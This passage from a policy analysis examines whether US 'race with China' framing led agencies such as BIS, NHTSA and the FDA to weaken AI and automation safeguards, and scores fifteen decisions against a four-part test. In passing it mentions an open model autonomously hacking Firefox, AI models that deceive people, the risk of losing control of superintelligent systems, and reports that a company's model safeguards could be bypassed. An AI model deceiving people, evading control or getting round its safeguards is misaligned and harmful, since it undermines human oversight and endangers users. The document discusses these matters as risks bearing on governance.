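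Abiri rebuts the claim that Chinese developers face no rules by reporting that a compulsory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot for about six months. But the example also shows that reviewing a model before release can delay it by more than the whole gap between the two countries. Chinese officials later cleared most leading models within weeks, once developers had standard paperwork to submit. Abiri argues more convincingly that the delay depended heavily on how the regulator ran the review.

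The USPTO's decisions raise the opposite question, whether inventors produce more when the government gives them stronger rights. Bessen and Hunt (2007), in *An Empirical Look at Software Patents*, studied the period after US law made software patents easier to get. Companies that acquired more of them tended to spend less on research relative to their size. Only 5% of the patents went to software publishers. Most went to large manufacturers, many of them in industries known for collecting patents as bargaining chips.

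The Federal Circuit assigns its judges at random, and some are readier than others to strike down patents. Galasso and Schankerman (2015) used this in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* to estimate that later inventors cite a patent about 50% more often after it is struck down, which suggests that the patent had been holding up their work. The increase occurred in computing and electronics but not in drugs or chemicals, and it came from small firms building on large firms' inventions.

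Patents do help the companies that own them. *What Is a Patent Worth?* (Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, 2020) compared start-ups whose applications happened to go to lenient or strict examiners. Winning a first patent raised a start-up's sales growth over the next five years by 80% on average, partly because it made raising money easier. The USPTO could cite this to support its view that patents attract investment. But a policy that helps start-ups get their first patents also helps large companies add to the many they already have, and none of these economists measured whether the United States gained on other countries.

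### Does speed make a country safer?

Abiri's third objection is about security. If dangerous abilities spread within months, others will soon be able to use them against the country that developed them first. Abiri expects more cyberattacks and false information in the near term, and later, models that help small groups make biological weapons. A country would be less prepared for these threats if it had dropped safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, to move faster. Eventually developers may build systems that nobody can reliably control, and a mistake made in a hurry could be impossible to reverse.

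There is now good evidence that AI hacking abilities spread quickly. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It used security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out how to attack the flaws they repaired. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome. Barry estimates that the best closed models had comparable hacking abilities six or seven months earlier.

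But no American testing rule would have bound GLM-5.3's developer. And if American companies had those six or seven months first, they could have used them to find and fix flaws before cheap attacks became possible. A short lead can therefore make a country safer if somebody uses it for defence. Abiri accepts that the answer depends on what a temporary advantage delivers, but says little about this defensive use.

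Abiri answers several arguments for speed, including the claim that democracies must build the most powerful systems first so that those systems reflect democratic values. Abiri replies that being first is no protection if others can copy or steal the model, but one of the examples is wrong. Abiri says Meta lost control of Llama 3 through a leak, but Meta published that model's weights itself. The leak cited in the footnote was of the first Llama model, in 2023.

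Another argument is that researchers need advanced systems to study before they can learn to make them safe. Abiri points out that researchers already have full access to models that deceive people and still can't reliably stop the deception. Staged releases and compulsory tests would still allow research. Biologists similarly continued experimenting with recombinant DNA under strict containment rules after a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California.

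The hardest argument to answer is that if a country falls behind, hardly anyone has to follow its safety rules, however good they are. R Street wrote that the United States must lead so that privacy, civil rights and other values "continue to thrive globally". The history of export controls partly supports this. The Biden administration could attach strict security conditions to the AI Diffusion Rule because foreign companies needed American chips. In June 2026 Lutnick could make Anthropic withdraw two models because the company was American, but he had no comparable power over a Chinese model that anyone could already download.

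Yet governments can also get companies to obey by controlling access to customers. The EU doesn't have the leading AI models or chips, but American developers have to comply with its AI Act if they want to sell there. This works on companies that want to sell openly in a large market, but does little to restrain a hostile government or a criminal running a downloaded model.

The argument is therefore a good reason to protect the lead in chips, which has lasted for years and gives Washington something to withhold. It is a much weaker reason to drop a test that delays a model by a month. If that delay cut the lead of American models from 93 days to 63, few foreign governments would change their minds about accepting American safety rules.

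## Does race framing systematically displace safety?

The wish to lead in AI could push safety aside even where doing so does little to secure the lead. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that an AI race, or just the narrative of one, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) likewise argued that a race makes technical precautions less likely, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

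Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, explains that the fiction is a race between the United States and China for a decisive strategic advantage. The fiction is dangerous because governments that believe in such a race may start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

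That paper cites a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that makes the reasoning precise. In the model, two teams race to build a powerful AI. Each chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, and more care slows it down. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of care. The teams also have a level of "enmity", which is 0 if a team doesn't mind the other winning and 1 if it thinks losing to the other would be as bad as a disaster.

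If both teams know who is ahead, the leader chooses a level of care equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5 and runs a 50% risk of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the leader chooses 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

Race framing plausibly increases enmity, since it presents a rival's victory as a catastrophe. But in this model a bigger lead makes the leader more careful, so someone who accepts it could support both calmer language and strict export controls. The model also describes developers, who choose their own level of care, whereas an agency has a statute to apply and may have no stake in which company finishes first.

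In securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver helped develop in the 1990s, a speaker presents something as a threat to survival and persuades an audience to accept emergency measures outside normal politics. The emergency measure might be skipping a safety review if the threat is losing to China, or taking a model off the market if the threat is the AI itself.

### Can security language help safety?

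Some people think treating AI as a security matter brings safety research the attention and money it needs. Some of the evidence comes from critics who wish the money went elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that Britain's AI Security Institute backs an international project on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes governments for setting up taskforces on frontier AI while laws on workers' rights and surveillance fall behind.

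These examples show that fear of AI, as distinct from fear of losing a race, can motivate funding for safety work. Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, has long worried about global catastrophes and didn't need a foreign rival as a reason to fund this work.

Policymakers sometimes consider fears about competition and safety together. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Peter Wildeford's summary of a congressional hearing that covered the race with China, the risk that any nation could lose control of a superintelligence, and mass unemployment. A politician who comes to hear about China may therefore also learn about loss of control. The US standards agency kept its tests for severe misuse after officials redefined them as security work, which also supports the view that the two concerns can coexist.

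### What researchers have counted

Several researchers have measured the language of competition, but none of the studies below connects it to what agencies then did about safety.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. One theme it identifies is "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. For example, an Nvidia executive told senators to balance security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". Democrats held the Senate majority at the time, so this was not only a Republican theme. Leach gives representative quotations but no frequencies, so the study cannot show how common the argument was or whether it changed anyone's vote.

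For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the think tank IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 organizations' submissions on the AI Action Plan. Although the government had asked how to sustain American dominance, 605 recommendations, about one in eight, were about collecting evidence of AI's risks. Another 194 were about export controls, and most of those called for stronger or more effective controls. The race framing in the question evidently didn't stop organizations from asking for safety.

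Leading AI developers, by contrast, tended to focus on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement and to avoid evidence of risks, according to IFP. The Conference Board's *Future of AI Policy* found that technology firms often presented American leadership as a contest between political systems. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, with at least one in every policy proposal. The displacement hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the pattern shows only what companies requested, not what the government decided.

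*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), an attempt to compare governments, counted 112 mentions of national strategic development in Chinese AI governance documents (45 of them about global technological leadership) and 86 mentions of security and controllability. The paper's percentages add up to 107, so the raw counts are safer to use. They suggest that Chinese officials write about both leadership and control.

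*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) mapped which terms occur together in American, European and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. The five best-connected terms in the American texts were "risk", "AI", "right", "privacy" and "automated system", none of which is about rivalry. But a document that removes a safeguard can still use the word "risk" many times, so this finding is weak evidence about whether race framing displaces safety.

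Automatic scoring can mislead even more. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) measures how similar a policy's wording is to descriptions of various goals. Biden's order on AI infrastructure, which has "leadership" in its title, scored 67 for energy and resources but only 55 for global competitiveness, the lowest of its six scores in that group. Such a method detects a document's main subject but can miss the reason given for the policy.

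### A test for displacement

Since no study answers the question directly, the best available evidence is the decisions themselves. A decision counts as a clear displacement of safety if it meets four conditions:

- Officials were already weighing a safety consideration.
- They then weakened or removed it.
- They publicly gave competitiveness as a reason.
- No other reason they gave would have been enough.

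The last condition, the strictest, excludes decisions that officials could have justified the same way if no other country were developing AI. Three agencies not yet discussed here, all with duties on safety or risk, make the test harder to apply.

### Driverless cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whose repeal of an airbag rule led to the *State Farm* case, also regulates driverless cars. On 24 April 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a new framework for them, saying "We're in a race with China to out-innovate" (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework*, 2025). The first of the framework's three principles was nevertheless the safety of cars already on the road.

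NHTSA still requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but it has shortened the list of crashes they must report. In *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), NHTSA explained that some types of crash had seldom led to any follow-up, or that automation was unlikely to have contributed much to them. Most crashes that were reportable before still are. NHTSA's reasons for dropping the rest do not depend on foreign competition, and if they are correct, the change reduces safety very little.

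The agency also made it easier to get exemptions from vehicle standards. Between 2016 and 2025, it had let companies use more than 460 imported automated vehicles for purposes such as research and demonstrations, but it had not offered the same exemption for American-built vehicles. Extending the exemption to them is plainly a competitiveness measure, but it mostly removes an advantage that imports had.

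For commercial exemptions, NHTSA replaced conditions fixed for a vehicle's whole life with permissions the agency can change. A company might start with slow trips in one district and later ask to cover the whole city. That could speed up deployment, but it also lets the agency impose new conditions when something goes wrong.

The clearest loss was AV STEP, a programme NHTSA proposed on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. Companies that volunteered would have reported more data and submitted to independent assessment, and could have received exemptions in return. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, mainly because it expected "sparse participation", according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Carmakers had complained about the reporting burden.

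The National Safety Council had suggested the opposite remedy of making the programme compulsory. This resembles *State Farm*, where the agency failed to consider a stricter alternative. But an agency has more freedom to abandon a proposal than to repeal a rule, and NHTSA's stated grounds for withdrawing this proposal did not depend on China.

On the same day, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars that no human will ever drive. The announcement, as quoted in *NHTSA moves to drop manual brake-pedal requirement for driverless-only vehicles* (Alvarez, 2026), begins "If we want America to lead the way". But the cars would still have to stop within the same distance, and their parking brakes would have to hold them on a 20% slope for five minutes. Here officials made a competitiveness argument for a change that would probably have little effect on safety.

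NHTSA also plans to add requirements. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants tests of how driverless cars behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) links the effort to incidents such as Waymo cars driving through construction zones and failing to stop for school buses. The Office of Management and Budget lists the plan among upcoming rules and expects the tests to be objective and repeatable.

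Morrison hopes to finish the requirements before Trump's term ends in January 2029. The lighter crash reporting began in June 2025, so for up to three and a half years the public may have fewer crash reports while the new tests are not yet in place. Even if NHTSA ends up with better safety rules, reducing reporting before adding the tests favours deployment.

### Health software and the government's own AI

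The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps doctors make decisions. One condition is that doctors can check the basis for the software's recommendations. In 2022 the FDA read this exemption narrowly and treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options.

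The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program that recommends a single drug for a patient could therefore reach a hospital without the FDA checking how often it is wrong.

This weakens a safety check, although the doctor must still be able to examine the software's reasoning. But the guidance rests on the FDA's reading of the 2016 law, and Commissioner Marty Makary defended the change mainly as a way to remove unnecessary regulation and encourage innovation. Officials could have made the same argument even if the United States had no foreign rival.

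The budget office tells federal agencies how they may use AI themselves. Its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 replaced Biden's version, as Trump's order on AI dominance required. Agencies must still test "high-impact" systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and give people a way to appeal. For example, a veterans' hospital that uses AI to decide who needs urgent care must meet these requirements or stop using the system, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

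So the administration kept most of the safeguards, even in a document meant to carry out its dominance policy. But it dropped Biden's separate requirements to look for and reduce discrimination and to let people opt out where practicable. It also gave agencies until April 2026 to comply; Biden's deadline had been December 2024. As at the standards agency, officials were more willing to give up work on bias than tests of whether a system works.

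### Fifteen decisions

The table applies the four conditions, in order, to 15 American decisions. A dash means the decision failed an earlier condition. The table leaves out the Qualcomm case, which concerned mobile networks, and proposals that are still open, such as the FTC's statement on state AI laws.

| Decision | Was safety already a consideration? | Did officials weaken it? | Was competitiveness a stated reason? | Were the other stated reasons insufficient? |
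|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent office: *Desjardins* ruling, 2025 | No | — | — | — |
| Copyright Office: study of AI training, 2025 | No | — | — | — |
| Justice Department: HPE–Juniper settlement, 2025 | No | — | — | — |
| Justice Department: Google keeps its AI investments, 2025 | No | — | — | — |
| FTC: Rytr order cancelled, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| BIS: AI Diffusion Rule withdrawn, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
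| Commerce Department: H20 sales to China allowed, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| BIS: H200 sales to China opened, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commerce Department: licence required for Anthropic's models, 2026 | Yes | No | — | — |
| NIST: AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| NIST: revision of its risk framework, ordered 2025 | Yes | Not yet | — | — |
| NHTSA: shorter crash reporting list, 2025 | Yes | Slightly | Yes | No |
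| NHTSA: AV STEP withdrawn, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | — |
| FDA: guidance on decision software, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | — |
| Budget office: memo on federal AI use, 2025 | Yes | In part | Yes | Unclear |

Officials were already weighing safety in 11 of the 15 decisions. They weakened it, at least slightly, in nine of those 11 and gave competitiveness as a reason in seven of the nine. Only two of those seven decisions to weaken safety clearly can't be explained by the other stated reasons alone, and two more are uncertain.

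Another person could score some of these decisions differently and count as few as one case or as many as four, depending on how strict they are. BIS also objected to the Diffusion Rule's cost to companies, and someone who thinks that was a sufficient reason would remove that case. In the H200 case, the government also wanted a share of the sales, though BIS did not publish that as its reason.

The two clear cases both come from BIS, whose statute names leadership as a goal. The FTC, by contrast, needs a reason that fits its own law, so its lawyers will supply one even if the commissioners are thinking mainly about China. The last condition therefore probably misses some displacements at other agencies.

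The count of seven, by contrast, may include decisions that the leadership argument didn't affect. Since Trump's order of January 2025, officials have had good reason to mention American leadership in almost any document about AI.

### Four other explanations

Much of the loosening could be ordinary deregulation. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies, including those with no role in AI, to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a delay in a requirement that covers ordinary cars. Sidley's *Department of Transportation Announces a Streamlined Regulatory Exemption Process for Autonomous Vehicles* also quotes Duffy's statement on a general deregulation package from May 2025. He said the department was cutting outdated rules that "waste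 taxpayer dollars" and didn't mention China.

General deregulation explains the FDA's guidance and much of what NHTSA did at least as well as race framing does, but it doesn't explain why the same administration required a licence for Anthropic's models.

Lobbying is harder to separate from race framing, because companies use the framing when they lobby. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. If such an argument succeeds, lobbying and race framing are both causes of the outcome.

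Commercial interest can also be visible without any mention of China. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, suspects that NHTSA's October 2026 equipment proposal suits one company because, Carter says, only Tesla has a car without a steering wheel. This is slightly overstated, since Amazon's Zoox also has one, but few companies would benefit immediately.

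Companies don't seem to win by submitting large amounts of technical evidence, at least in public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 comments and found that businesses introduced less evidence than other commenters, after adjusting for comment length. It also cites Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. But comments are only one way to lobby an agency, and HPE made its national security argument in private meetings.

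Companies also use race framing against each other, as Nvidia and Anthropic did over chip sales to China. The framing helped both make their case, but it did not determine which one officials listened to.

Legal merit almost completely explains some decisions, such as the Rytr cancellation and the *Desjardins* ruling. It explains little about the decisions of BIS, which had wide discretion to keep or drop its controls.

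The remaining explanation is the change of president, which can be tested against the framing because Biden's officials talked about a race too.

### The same framing under two presidents

Transformer cites Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Many of those officials feared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most tasks, was near, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. On this reasoning, the United States should deny China chips and guard its own model weights, and the AI Diffusion Rule did both.

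Several of Trump's advisers rejected that premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Both administrations believed in a race, but they defined winning differently. David Sacks said it meant having the world run on American technology instead of China's, which is a reason to sell chips and remove obstacles for chipmakers.

This is strong evidence that race framing alone doesn't lead to weaker safeguards. The change of president better explains the reversal in early 2025, because the framing was there before and after. The race also had support from both parties in Congress, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026).

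But the change of president can't explain reversals within Trump's term, such as those over H20 sales and Anthropic's models. The framing didn't change during that time either. The state of trade talks changed in the H20 case, and in the Anthropic case a report emerged that people could bypass the models' safeguards.

Race framing may still have made some of these choices easier. An official who wants to drop a safeguard can present the decision as patriotic, and colleagues who object risk seeming willing to let China win. The framing may also do harm that doesn't appear in agency decisions. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the Action Plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

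### The problem of choosing the cases

This report includes each of the 15 decisions because officials, companies or critics connected it with American leadership in AI, or because an agency with a safety role acted under a policy that made that connection. Because the decisions are not a random sample, they can show that displacement happens, but not how often.

Suppose agencies make 100 decisions about AI safeguards in a year. Officials mention leadership in 20 of them and weaken a safeguard in 10 of those. They also weaken a safeguard in 40 of the 80 decisions that don't mention leadership. Officials weaken a safeguard half the time either way, so mentioning leadership makes no difference. But a researcher who searches for the word "leadership" will find 10 apparent displacements and miss the other 40 decisions that weakened a safeguard.

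Selection can also hide displacement, because a dropped investigation may leave no record. There is usually no record either when officials never propose a safety rule because they expect the White House to say it would help China. The four conditions can't detect this second kind of displacement, since they apply only where a safeguard already existed.

Tran and colleagues show how to avoid part of the problem. They searched for documents about AI in the Federal Register, where agencies publish rules and requests for comment. They included documents regardless of the reasons the agencies gave, and ended up with 40 from 10 agencies. Their selection still has gaps, because they kept only documents that led to some government response, and dropped investigations don't appear in the Register. But a researcher could take a similar set and record separately whether officials used race framing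 and what happened to safety.

Software could do part of the first task. *RheFrameDetect* (2021) searches news articles about AI for descriptions of competition between countries or companies. It would count "China is outpacing other countries" in a discussion of technology but ignore a sentence about a trade war unrelated to AI. Someone would have to test it on official documents, where "leadership" is often a stock phrase.

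To show that race framing *systematically* displaces safety, a researcher would need evidence that officials weaken safeguards more often when they invoke the race than when they make similar choices without invoking it. The difference would have to appear at several agencies, not only at BIS, and hold within a single presidency. The researcher would also have to rule out that officials first decide to loosen a rule and then cite the race to justify it.

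That comparison is difficult in the United States after January 2025 because so few federal documents on AI now omit any mention of leadership. Britain and the European Union offer a partial comparison, since both loosened safeguards without race framing. Some of the American decisions might have gone the same way without it.
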